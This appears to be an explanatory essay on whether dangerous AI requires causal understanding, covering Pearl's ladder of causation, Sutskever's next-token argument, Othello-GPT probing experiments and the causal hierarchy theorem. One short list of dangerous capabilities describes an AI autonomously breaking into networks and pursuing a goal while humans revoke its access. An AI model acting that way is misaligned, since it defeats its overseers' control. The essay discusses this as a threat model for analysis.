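# Whether dangerous AI requires causal understanding, and whether scale or algorithms produce it

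## What causal understanding is, and the three questions in dispute

Causal understanding is the ability to say correctly what would happen under an action or a change, beyond knowing what usually occurs together. Researchers disagree about whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system needs it to become dangerous, and about whether the usual way of building such systems produces it. Both disputes depend on the distinction between correlation and causation, which a barometer illustrates. A storm often follows when the needle falls, so the needle helps predict the weather, but pushing it down with a finger brings no storm. Low air pressure causes both the needle's fall and the storm. A common cause of this kind, which makes two variables move together although neither affects the other, is called a confounder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* credits the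 example to a 1969 work by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about the world into three levels, a scheme that goes by the name of the ladder of causation. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, gives each level its own notation. For the barometer the levels are:

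- Association, or seeing, written P(y | x): how likely is a storm, given that the needle stands low?
- Intervention, or doing, written P(y | do(x)): how likely is a storm if someone sets the needle low? The "do" marks a variable that somebody sets from outside, as an experimenter does, in place of observing its value.
- Counterfactual, or imagining, written P(y_x | x′, y′): the needle fell yesterday and a storm came, but would it have come if someone had held the needle up?

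Some invented numbers make the gap between seeing and doing concrete. Let pressure be low on 20% of days, with a storm on 70% of those days and on 5% of the rest. Let the needle be slightly unreliable, standing low on 95% of low-pressure days and on 5% of the others. A storm then comes on about 59% of the days with a low needle and on about 6% of the days with a high one, which is a strong association. To get the effect of setting the needle, Pearl's formula for a case with one confounder averages over pressure at its natural frequency:

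P(storm | do(needle low)) = Σ P(storm | needle low, pressure) × P(pressure)

At any given pressure, the needle makes no difference to the chance of a storm, so the sum is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.18. Forcing the needle high gives the same figure, so storms come on 18% of days whatever anyone does to the barometer.

The calculation assumed that pressure drives the needle and not the reverse, but the weather records do not contain that information. If the needle controlled the pressure and the pressure controlled the storms, the records could show exactly the same frequencies, but pushing the needle down would raise the chance of a storm to 59%. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) states that observational data usually fit more than one causal diagram. A formal proof also shows that one level of the ladder does not, in general, determine the next.

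A causal model supplies the missing part by describing which variables influence which, and how strongly, so that we can compute the effect of any intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) sets out the standard form, in which each variable has an equation that gives its value in terms of its direct causes. One equation gives the needle's position from the pressure and some friction, and another gives the storm from the pressure and the rest of the weather. To work out what happens when someone sets the needle by hand, we replace the needle's equation with the chosen value and leave the storm's equation alone. To work out what would have happened yesterday if the needle had been held up, we first infer yesterday's pressure and other conditions, then rerun the equations with the needle held up, and the storm still comes. A table of correlations has no equations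 to replace, and it doesn't show the direction of influence, because the needle correlates with the pressure exactly as much as the pressure correlates with the needle.

Acting on a misleading correlation only wastes effort in the barometer case, but it can also do harm, as in an example from Park and Lee. Physicians at a clinic give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of their patients and treatment 1 to everyone else. If everybody received treatment 0, the youngest 40% would recover. Suppose that only the youngest 30% would recover if everybody received treatment 1, so treatment 0 is better. In the clinic's records, nobody on treatment 0 recovers, because all of them are old, while 37.5% of those on treatment 1 do. Anyone who relied on these records would choose the worse treatment, and more records from the same clinic would only make the misleading figures more precise.

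Although the physicians acted, their choices depended on the patients' age, so they were not interventions in the strict sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives a similar case: if an experimenter looks up the air pressure and sets a barometer's needle to match, the needle still predicts storms even though a person set it. An intervention has to be independent of the other causes of the outcome, as it is when a coin flip decides who gets which drug. This matters for AI because much of the written record describes people who acted for reasons, and those reasons may also have affected the outcomes.

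A world model is any internal representation from which a system can predict how its environment behaves, and it need not be a causal model. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, uses the term both for models that only predict what comes next and for models that predict how the environment responds to an action. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose criteria that concern only the current state of the world and leave the effects of actions to future work. A network that tracked air pressure internally could meet these criteria and still be wrong about what happens when someone pushes the barometer's needle.

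### How a language model learns

The dispute centres on large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Developers train them in stages, starting with pretraining, in which the model receives the start of a passage and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of one). *Words as Difference Makers* (Pietsch 2026) gives the loss for each prediction as −log q, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that really came next. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to lower this loss. GPT-3 already had 175 billion parameters in 2020, and the training text can run to trillions of tokens.

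*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in pretraining, the model receives the true next token after each guess, whatever it predicted. Its outputs therefore never change what it receives next. This bears directly on causation because the learning is passive, meaning that the model learns from records of the world without choosing any action that affects it.

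In the later stages of training, developers first fine-tune the model on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces whole answers of its own and receives a score for them. The score may come from a second model that approximates human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check, such as whether the code compiles. Answers that score well become more likely. Because the feedback in reinforcement learning depends on the model's own actions, a language model trained this way is not a purely passive learner, though it received most of its text passively.

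### "Scale or algorithms", and the content of the data

Scale is the amount of computation, data and parameters used in training. Confidence in scale rests on measurements from 2020, cited by Pietsch, which found that prediction loss falls as a power law in each of these three quantities. For computation, the pattern held over eight orders of magnitude. The loss measures how well a model predicts text, and the dispute is over whether the model also gains causal understanding as the loss falls.

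Algorithmic choice covers everything in training other than scale and the content of the data: the architecture, the format of the input, the objective, and whether the model acts. These choices help determine a learning method's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some explanations of the data over others that fit equally well. The ordinary barometer and the absurd one fit the same records, so a learner that has only those records needs some bias to favour the right one. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) treats the outcome as depending jointly on a bias towards low complexity, the training tasks and the architecture. The effects of scale and algorithm are also hard to separate. *CausalNTP* (2026) proposes a new training objective that recovers the true causes when the network finds the simplest solution, and it says that more data and larger models encourage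 this preference for simplicity.

The phrase "scale or algorithms" also leaves out a third factor, the content of the data. Van Duijn and colleagues discuss an experiment with models that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. A model trained on random games passed tests of whether it had a coherent picture of the game, and a model trained on human championship games did not. They attribute this to random play reaching positions that good players avoid. Similarly, another hundred years of barometer readings would add more data without settling whether the needle affects the weather, which someone could find out by moving the needle by hand for an afternoon.

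### Dangerous levels, and the three views

"Dangerous" needs pinning down as well. Four capabilities serve as the measure:

- Serious help to a human attacker. The system gives working instructions, and help when a step fails, to someone who could not otherwise build a weapon or disable a power grid.
- Autonomous cyber operations. It finds a weakness in a computer network, breaks in and reaches its target without a person directing the steps.
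- Mass persuasion. It changes what large numbers of people believe or do.
- Pursuit of an aim in unfamiliar conditions against people who adapt. It keeps working towards a goal while humans who have noticed revoke its access, change their systems and try to mislead it.

Someone could reasonably think that an AI needs causal understanding to outlast an opponent but not to help an attacker. A human attacker carries out the attack, can report back when something goes wrong, and may need little information that isn't already written down. Opponents who adapt keep changing the conditions, so regularities from the old conditions stop holding. Researchers call such a change between training and use a distribution shift.

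The debate is about three separate questions. Is causal understanding necessary for those levels? Does training for prediction produce it? If so, is more scale enough? The main views on them are as follows.

| View | Necessary for dangerous levels? | Does prediction produce it? | Is more scale enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate prediction forces a model to learn causes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prediction alone cannot reach causes | Yes | No | No, new algorithms are needed |
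| AI can be dangerous without causal understanding | No | Either answer fits | Either answer fits |

Few writers defend a whole row. Pietsch defends the middle position in the top row, that language models do extract causal structure from text. He cites the view of Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, that predicting the next word well leads a model to discover the hidden laws behind the data. He does not argue there that dangerous AI needs such structure. On the other side, Pearl holds that no amount of passive observation can reveal the effects of interventions. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies this to virtually all current language models, which it places on the lowest level of the ladder. Its argument covers systems that learn only from observation, which describes a model fresh from pretraining better than one that has also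 gone through reinforcement learning.

Someone could also hold that prediction yields some causal understanding but that scaling will stall for lack of the right data, which makes the answers yes, yes and no. The question of necessity has its own mathematical literature, which measures an agent by its regret, or how much worse it does than the best possible policy for the same task.

Each row has different practical implications. If prediction forces causal learning and scale suffices, danger should grow with spending on computation. If new algorithms are needed, research is the thing to watch. If dangerous AI doesn't require causal understanding, a proof that language models lack it would be no reason to worry less.

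### Three standards of evidence

People who agree on the questions can still disagree about what would count as an answer, and much of the argument arises because they switch between three standards.

The easiest test to apply is whether a model answers correctly. But if a language model says that pushing a barometer's needle down won't bring a storm, the answer could come from a causal model or from any of the many texts that use the example. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seven models could use the concepts they defined. The models were asked to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of their definitions were correct. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still failed 40% of the time at producing an example and 40% of the time at editing one. At recognising examples, the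 models made a little over half as many errors as guessing would. All seven date from 2024 or early 2025, so these rates are no guide to current systems. The gap between defining a concept and using it is still relevant, because a person who can define a haiku can normally recognise one.

Robust behaviour is a stricter standard, requiring performance to hold up when conditions change. Van Duijn and colleagues recount a study of models that learned from taxi rides in Manhattan and predicted the next turn almost perfectly. Performance collapsed when the researchers introduced valid but unlikely detours, a weakness that measuring accuracy on ordinary rides had not revealed.

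Internal representation concerns what goes on inside the network. Li and colleagues point out that a program could predict every board position in tic-tac-toe perfectly from a lookup table, without anything that deserves to be called a model of the game. So researchers use probes, simple functions that try to read some fact about the world from the network's internal activity. In the best-known case, researchers could read the board from inside another Othello network, and when they edited that internal board, the network's predicted moves became legal for the edited position. The edit is the stronger evidence, because a network can contain information that it never uses. Interpretability researchers who call a representation "causal" often mean that it influences the network's output, not that it represents causes in the world.

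Two sides in an argument can easily switch among all three standards without noticing. One side cites exam results, the other answers with the detours, and the first replies with the Othello board. All of these findings can be true at once, and which one matters depends on the capability at issue. A human attacker may need only correct answers. For a system that must outlast people who adapt, the relevant test is robust behaviour, and evidence about internals is useful mainly for predicting how that behaviour would hold up in untested conditions.

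## The view that accurate prediction forces a model to learn causes

Ilya Sutskever gave the best-known form of this argument in March 2023, when he was chief scientist of OpenAI. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had raised the objection that a system trained to imitate people can only match them. Sutskever replied that "predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality" that produced the token. He agreed that the model learns statistics, but said it can compress the statistics of text only by capturing the human thoughts, feelings and ideas that create them. He thought a good enough predictor could work out what someone wiser than anyone in its data would do.

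A predictor that gives the next token a probability of q can be used to compress that token to about −log₂ q bits, so a lower prediction loss means a shorter file. A long list of coin flips usually can't be shortened, but someone who knows how the moon moves can replace much of a year's tide tables with a few formulas. Sutskever claims that text is like the tide tables, and that to describe it briefly, a model needs to capture whatever made people write it.

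### The argument and its premises

In a conversation that same month with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, Sutskever gave the example of a detective novel with a complicated plot and many characters and clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and is about to name the murderer, and the model has to predict the next word, the murderer's name. Sutskever argued that the better a model gets at this, the better it understands the story. Alan Thompson's edited transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), also records him calling text "a projection of the world", and NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023) reports much the same remark.

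Supporters of this view could point to an early experiment at OpenAI. In 2017 Alec Radford trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon product reviews (82 million of them, according to The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*). One neuron in the network tracked whether the reviewer was pleased or annoyed. Nobody had trained the network to detect mood, but pleased and annoyed people choose different words, so tracking mood made the next character easier to predict.

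Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a similar argument in *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their example is a record, somewhere on the internet, of a student interviewing a physics professor, who thinks in silence and then answers. To predict the answer accurately, a model has to predict the professor's silent thoughts about what the question means, what the professor knows, and how that knowledge applies. A model that can do this for a new answer can reason about physics at least as well as the professor. Memorising old text wouldn't be enough, because the answer isn't in it.

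Neither version mentions causal models, but the step to them is short. Students ask professors what would happen if they doubled the voltage or took off the insulation, and those are questions about interventions. A model that reliably predicts correct answers to new questions of this kind can say what would happen under an action. That much is hard to deny, since predicting a correct new answer is almost the same thing as giving one. The real uncertainty is whether training ever produces such a predictor, and for that the argument needs the following steps:

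1. Processes in the world produce text.
2. A predictor that tracks those processes makes smaller errors than one that doesn't.
3. Training finds whatever lowers the error.
4. Therefore, enough training yields a model of the processes, including what causes what.

### A machine with two modes

An invented example shows how strongly training can favour tracking a process. Suppose a model learns from many logbooks, each from a machine that runs in one of two equally common modes, A or B. Page one of each logbook states the mode, and the later pages contain yes/no readings. In mode A, 90% of the readings are yes, and in mode B, 90% are no.

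A predictor that ignores the mode and the earlier readings can do no better than give yes and no a probability of one half each, which costs −log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit per reading. A predictor that carries the mode forward from page one gives the likelier reading a probability of 0.9. It pays −log₂ 0.9 = 0.152 bits nine times out of ten and −log₂ 0.1 = 3.322 bits the rest of the time, so its average cost is:

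0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.47 bits

The saving is 0.53 bits per reading. Over 100 readings that adds up to 53 bits, so the second predictor typically assigns the actual log a probability about ten quadrillion times higher than the first does.

Most of this saving remains without page one, because the best possible predictor can infer the mode from the readings. It needs 1 bit for the first reading, an average of 0.68 bits for the second and 0.59 for the third, and it approaches 0.47 as the log goes on. So Sutskever is right, at least, that training for prediction rewards a network for working out a state that nobody wrote down, which is more than "just statistics" suggests.

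The reduction in bits doesn't show what causes what, though. Suppose the mode has no effect on the readings, and the temperature of the factory hall controls both. On hot days a thermostat puts the machine in mode A, and the heat makes 90% of the readings come out yes. On cold days the thermostat puts it in mode B, and the cold makes 90% come out no. The logs look the same as before, and a predictor that tracks the mode still averages 0.47 bits per reading. But when an engineer switches the machine from A to B by hand on a hot day, the share of yes readings falls to 10% if the mode controls the readings and stays at 90% if the temperature does.

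When each log contains only one reading, a model with the direction of influence reversed can fit the logs equally well. If the reading comes first and sets the mode with 90% reliability, each of the four combinations of mode and reading occurs as often as it did when the mode set the reading. The 0.53 bits are the mutual information between mode and reading, which is the same in both directions. The rival models would predict different readings in logs where an engineer had flipped the switch by hand. Written reports of experiments may therefore matter to the argument.

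### The board inside the Othello network

Researchers have looked for hidden states of this kind inside real networks, and the board game Othello has given the clearest results. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc may change colour several times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show the current colour of each disc.

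In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small eight-layer GPT to see what a network could learn from such lists alone. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. The researchers trained it only to predict the next move, without giving it the rules or telling it which squares are next to each other. They trained one network on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on championship games.

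The network trained on random games was tested on games it had not seen in training, and its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. To test whether it had memorised sequences, the researchers trained another network without any game that opened at C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of the game tree, yet the error rate on the normal test games was just 0.02%. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a lookup table couldn't explain this result, because it would have no entries for the missing games.

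The researchers then trained probes to read the state of each square from the network's internal activity. Linear probes, which can only take weighted sums, were wrong at least 20% of the time. Probes with one extra layer of computation did much better, as the table shows.

| | Random games | Championship games | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training games | 20 million | about 112,000 | none |
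| Illegal top predictions | 0.01% | 5.17% | 93.29% |
| Lowest error of the nonlinear probe | 1.7% | 9.4% | 25.4% |

The championship set was nearly 180 times smaller, so the gap between the two trained networks could come from the amount of data, the style of play, or both.

Low probe error alone is weak evidence, partly because the network may never use the board. A powerful probe might also take the moves from the network's activity and compute the board itself, as the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda points out in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*. The poor results on the untrained network count against this second possibility, and an editing experiment tested whether the network uses the board.

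In that experiment, Li and colleagues adjusted the network's internal activity until the probe's reading for one square changed, then let the network finish its prediction. If the edited board had eight legal moves, for example, they took the network's top eight predictions and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves missed. Without the edit, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors because they still fitted the original board. The edit reduced that average to 0.12. On boards that no legal game could reach, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

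The most impressive results are on impossible boards, which no legal game can reach. Nothing in the training data could have shown the network which moves are legal there, so it must have computed them from the board. It also correctly predicted what follows when someone sets a disc from outside, which is close to an intervention, though only within the game.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) gave a simpler account in a follow-up, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They found that the network records each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white, which makes sense for a network that predicts both players' moves. Linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy when classifying discs as "mine" or "yours", compared with about 75% for black and white. The researchers could then edit the network's board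 by adding a fixed vector to the activity at each layer. Errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10 when they flipped a disc and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased one. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT’s Emergent Representations*, rebuilt the linear probes and also reported near-perfect edits.

These results support the claims that tracking a hidden process lowers prediction error and that training can find such a process unaided. They are weaker evidence about causes in ordinary text, because Othello is an unusually easy case. In the random games, each move was a random choice from the legal ones. The list of moves also contains everything that determines the board, so there can be no hidden common cause like the temperature of the factory hall. The training data was therefore similar to 20 million randomised experiments, whereas most of the people described in text acted for reasons.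 Nanda calls it speculative to extend the findings to language models, since Othello is far simpler than language and the network was probably larger than the task required.

### One board or many local rules

The edits show that the network uses a board, but not how it computes one. A person following a game would update the board after each move. The network can't do this within a single prediction because, as Nanda and colleagues point out, it would need a layer for each move. Games last up to 60 moves, and the network has eight layers.

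*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 analysis of the network's internals, concluded that the network probably combines many local rules. For example, if a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, one neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as that player's. The neuron applies this rule only to those four squares. It also fires in some cases where the conclusion is wrong, and later layers then have to correct the result. Other neurons respond to the patterns that make a particular move legal. Othello has 1,036 such patterns, and individual neurons in just three of the layers detected about three quarters of them almost perfectly. The researchers couldn't rule out that the network also contains a single compact method.

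The local rules are compatible with the earlier finding, because they could all feed into one internal board that later layers use. A commenter on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* suggested that such rules may be close to the best this architecture can do. But the rules give less reason to expect the model to cope with new conditions. Someone who understands how discs flip could play on a 10×10 board straight away, while a rule tied to A4, B4, C4 and D4 is of no use on a square that didn't exist in training.

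Evidence also suggests that the network sometimes bypasses its internal board. Nanda and colleagues checked which the network computed first, a correct board or a correct set of legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the moves increasingly came first. As the board fills up, it becomes more likely that every empty square is a legal move, so a simpler method may be enough. Yet when the researchers edited the internal board late in the game, the predictions still changed as expected, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the edit. The network seems to have both an internal board and shortcuts.

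A network can represent the board without using it to predict moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) describes a smaller, one-layer network that predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. Linear probes could read the board from it about as well as from the first layer of larger networks, but editing that board didn't change the predicted moves to match. In a four-layer network, the edits worked almost as well as in the original, and the larger networks predicted legal moves more than 99% of the time. These results fit the idea that a network has to start using the board to eliminate its last few errors, although a handful of network sizes is weak evidence for a general pattern.

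In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard applied new probing methods to seven models, including larger language models such as LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and concluded that they too learn the layout of the board. This makes it unlikely that the original finding was peculiar to one small network. But these models also learned the game from lists of Othello moves, so the result doesn't show that training on ordinary text teaches a model to represent medicine or a power grid as accurately.

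### How well the premises hold up

Text comes from processes in the world, but most of it passes through somebody's mind first. *How far can next-token prediction take us?* (2024), a blog post, makes this its main objection to Sutskever. It grants that prediction may recover how people think about the world, but denies that this is the same as recovering the world. The detective novel illustrates the problem, because no murder took place and the last page came from a novelist working out a plot.

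The objection matters most for causation where people are wrong or ignorant about causes. A perfect predictor of medical texts from 1750 would predict statements that bleeding a patient helps against fever. Where people have the causes right, a model of what they think gives the right answers as well. Some text, such as instrument readings and the output of computer programs, also involves little human interpretation. Sutskever's own example was that networks trained only on text can place red closer to orange than to blue, which he explained by saying that information about the visual world slowly leaks into text. On his view, networks can learn such facts from text, though he expected some to take far more text than images.

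Tracking a process often lowers the prediction error by very little. Suppose a novel of 80,000 words has eight equally likely suspects. Guessing the murderer's name at random gives a loss of log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so solving the crime lowers the loss by at most 3 bits, or about 0.00004 bits per word. Learning how the author uses commas would lower a network's loss much more. A predictor can also get part of the 3-bit reduction from a shortcut. If the first person the police arrest is never guilty in this genre, it can rule out one suspect and reduce the loss by about 0.2 bits without following the plot.

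The same applies to the machine logs. Suppose one document in a million is a log with 100 readings, and documents average 1,000 tokens. Tracking the mode then saves 53 bits in a billion tokens. Training stops at some finite error, and the model may not have learned to make such a small saving by then. Believers in scale can fairly reply that larger models trained on more text reach lower errors, and that as the common patterns run out, the remaining savings must come from rarer and harder ones. This supports gradual improvement more than a point at which a model has learned how the world works. The reply is also weaker if scaling slows, and Sutskever himself said that the age of scaling was giving way to an age of research, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever’s November 2025 interview* (2025).

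Training adjusts a network in small steps that each lower the error slightly, so it can only find solutions that such steps can reach and that the architecture can carry out. A shortcut and an accurate model both lower the error, so if training finds the shortcut first, the accurate model has less error left to remove. In late Othello positions, for instance, a method that gets nearly every legal move right without the full board leaves few errors for a representation of the board to correct. The network still represented the full board, presumably because it needed it earlier in the game. This suggests that the argument works well when many different predictions depend on the same hidden state and no single shortcut serves them all. Mood in product reviews meets this condition because it affects words throughout the review, while the identity of a murderer meets it less well because it may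 matter for only a single word.

Even a model trained to the lowest possible error might not learn causes, because different models can predict equally well. Some differences between such models are harmless. One network may record the discs on an Othello board as "mine" and "yours" and another as black and white, but anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between the two. The two explanations of the machine logs can't be translated this way, because they imply different results when an engineer flips the switch. If no log describes such an event, which explanation the network learns depends on its inductive bias, as with the barometer records, and that bias might favour the wrong one however large the network is. In experiments with planetary orbits, models have also predicted accurately without learning the law of gravity.

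This problem doesn't apply to the physics professor in the same way. Physics texts contain many correct statements about what happens when someone changes something, and a model that got the direction of causation wrong would predict those statements badly. The prediction argument is therefore strongest for subjects where people have already done the experiments and written about them at length, and weakest for a machine that nobody has experimented on.

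Yudkowsky and Soares also reply that developers no longer train models on prediction alone. In the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, they note that reinforcement learning makes a model's outputs partly a way of steering towards a result. They expect that even pure prediction would eventually produce some steering, because a model would have to direct its own attention to the relevant parts of a hard problem, and because the best way to predict the world is often to act on it, as a scientist does by running an experiment. The point about attention is plausible for any large network, but the point about experiments doesn't fit pretraining, where the model can't act on the world it is predicting.

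## The view that prediction alone cannot reach causes

Two explanations of the machine logs predict the readings equally well but differ on what happens when an engineer flips the switch. Pearl considers this normal. In 2018 he held that nobody can infer the effect of an intervention from passive observation alone, "regardless of how big the data". One of his examples is what would happen if a seller doubled the price. Old sales records may include days when the price was twice as high, but something raised it on those days, perhaps a shortage that also made customers rush to buy. Customers might respond differently to the same price on an ordinary day.

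Pearl also argued that a cleverer training objective would not help, because a system stays on the lowest level of the ladder as long as it optimises some property of the observed data and draws on nothing outside them. If he is right, the problem affects networks that fill in missing words or predict the next frame of a video as much as those that predict the next token.

### Two worlds with the same data

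The smallest example has two variables, X and Y, each either 0 or 1. In world A, X is a fair coin and Y copies it 90% of the time. In world B, Y is the fair coin and X copies it 90% of the time.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| X=1 and Y=1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| X=0 and Y=0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| X=1 and Y=0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| X=0 and Y=1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Chance of Y=1 when X happens to be 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
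| Chance of Y=1 under do(X=1) | 0.9 | 0.5 |

In world A, Y still copies X after someone sets X to 1, so Y is 1 with probability 0.9. In world B, Y is a coin flip that doesn't depend on X, so the probability stays at 0.5.

As with the machine logs, a learner that modeled world A when its data came from world B would predict just as well, so training would not correct the error. An experiment would quickly reveal it. If someone set X to 1 a hundred times, Y would be 1 about 90 times in world A and about 50 times in world B.

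The records narrow down the answer even if we allow for hidden common causes. On half of the occasions X was already 1, so setting it to 1 would have changed nothing. Those occasions contribute 0.45 to the chance of Y=1. On the other half, X was 0, and nobody has seen what Y would have been if X had been 1. The chance of Y=1 under do(X=1) could therefore be anything from 0.45 to 0.95. More data would give more precise estimates of the two ends of this range but would not narrow it.

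### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, proved a general version of this, which they named the causal hierarchy theorem. Let M* be the true causal model and M any other causal model of the same variables. L₁(M) stands for all the probabilities of seeing that M implies, L₂(M) for all its probabilities of doing, and L₃(M) for all its counterfactual ones. Doing "collapses" to seeing for M* if every model that matches it on seeing also matches it on doing:

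L₁(M) = L₁(M*) implies L₂(M) = L₂(M*), for every M

According to the theorem, the set of true models M* for which observational data determine the effects of interventions has measure zero. The same is true of the set for which the effects of interventions determine counterfactuals. Bareinboim and colleagues link the result to an older adage from the philosophy of science, "no causes in, no causes out".

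Here, "almost never" means that the exceptions have measure zero. A line drawn across a square has measure zero because a randomly thrown dart has zero chance of landing exactly on it, even though the line contains infinitely many points. So exceptions can exist. For example, if experiments show that a lamp always lights when the switch is on and never when it is off, they also establish the counterfactual that a lamp that is lit now would have been dark with the switch off. But if the lamp lights 99.9% of the time with the switch on and 0.1% of the time with it off, the experiments leave a little doubt, because this may be one of the rare occasions when it would have lit anyway.

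For two yes/no variables, the step from seeing to doing doesn't have even this kind of exception. The range of possible answers for do(X=1) is as wide as the probability that X is 0, and the range for do(X=0) is as wide as the probability that X is 1. These widths add up to 1, so they can't both be zero.

The theorem assumes that the learner already knows every observational probability exactly, so neither more data nor more computation gets around it. But its "almost all" refers to the mathematical space of possible causal models, and the systems people meet in practice aren't random draws from that space. They may be unusually simple, for example. A preference for simplicity could favour the right model in some cases, though not between worlds A and B, which are equally simple. The theorem rules out guaranteed success, but a learner can still guess correctly if its inductive bias happens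 to suit the world it is in.

### Why a bigger network doesn't help

A large enough neural network can approximate any function, but *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) shows that this does not ensure it will learn a causal model from the data that model generates. The paper builds causal models in which a neural network replaces each equation. Each network takes a variable's causes and some random noise as input, and outputs the variable's value.

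Xia and colleagues proved that, for any causal model with a finite number of discrete variables, some set of these networks matches it on observations, interventions and counterfactuals. They also proved that the causal hierarchy theorem still applies, so training the networks to reproduce the observational data almost never guarantees that they will predict the effects of interventions correctly. In the example of the two worlds, one solution computes Y from X and another computes X from Y. Both already fit the data perfectly, so adding parameters to improve the fit would not show which is right.

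### Assumptions that let causes be identified

Researchers still infer causes from observational records by adding assumptions. Statisticians who prefer formal frameworks other than Pearl's agree that these assumptions are necessary. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) write in *Causal Inference* that studying interventions requires assumptions beyond those needed to study associations.

An invented medical case from Bareinboim and colleagues shows how useful one assumption can be. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. With a certain drug, all resistant patients survive and all others die. Without it, 70% of the resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. If everyone took the drug, 25% would survive, and if nobody did, 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 40% would. But 95% of resistant patients have high blood pressure, which no other patient has, and doctors prescribe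 the drug to 90% of patients with high blood pressure and 10% of the rest. The drug therefore goes mostly to resistant patients, who are more likely to survive with or without it. In the records, 74% of treated patients survive, compared with 32% of untreated ones.

Someone who knows that the doctors went by blood pressure, and by nothing else that affects survival, can get the right answer from the same records. Within each blood-pressure group, it is then a matter of chance who received the drug:

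| Blood pressure | Share of patients | Survive with drug | Survive without drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 23.75% | 100% | 70% |
| Normal | 76.25% | 1.6% | 30.7% |
| Weighted average | | 25% | 40% |

This is the same averaging that gave the right answer for the barometer. Pearl's "back-door criterion" is a rule for choosing which variables to average over, given a diagram of what influences what. If nobody has measured the right variables, a set of rules called the do-calculus can sometimes still turn a question about doing into one about seeing, and when the diagram isn't enough for this, the failure is evident. The answer is only as reliable as the assumptions in the diagram, and Pearl notes that data on three variables may not be enough to confirm or refute the diagram that connects them.

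Some methods make assumptions about the form of the equations. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) mentions one called LiNGAM, which could find from measurements alone that altitude affects temperature. It assumes that effects are proportional to their causes, that random disturbances don't follow a bell curve, and that there is no hidden common cause. Under these assumptions, if we predict temperature from altitude, our errors are unrelated to altitude, but if we predict altitude from temperature, our errors still depend on temperature in subtle ways. This dependence shows that the second direction is wrong. If everything followed a bell curve, both directions would look the same.

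Other assumptions come from judgement. Pearl defends these in Peterman's interview *Turing Award Winner*, saying he needs no experiment to know that a rooster's crowing doesn't affect the sun. People have written down an enormous number of such judgements, and language models train on them.

### How Pearl's position moved

In 2018 Pearl wrote that no learning machine then in operation could answer questions about interventions it hadn't met before, such as what would happen if we banned cigarettes. In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, Mackenzie (2023) asked him whether ChatGPT and GPT-4 had changed his mind. Pearl had tested ChatGPT on an example from the first chapter of *The Book of Why*, which he and Mackenzie wrote together. In the example, a captain signals to two riflemen, both fire, and the prisoner dies. Pearl asked whether the prisoner would have lived if the first rifleman had held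 his fire. After some prompting, ChatGPT answered that the prisoner would still have died, because the second rifleman's shot would have killed him.

Pearl called this an A+ answer and said he had to reconsider his proof. He had not considered that the training text could contain causal information. He said the restrictions of the ladder "do not hold anymore", because text can contain information from the two higher levels. That overstates the change. The theorem still holds, but it was wrong to assume that a model trained by prediction has only observational data. A sentence such as "I set X to 1 and Y stayed where it was" reports an intervention, even if the model reading it only predicts words. In the Peterman interview, Pearl says more carefully that language models don't violate the ladder, because their input includes information from the higher levels.

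He didn't concede that ChatGPT had a causal model. He told Mackenzie that someone who asked it about vaccinations, in a problem with the same structure as the firing squad problem, would have to prompt it from scratch. His claim was about a 2023 system, and newer models may well behave differently.

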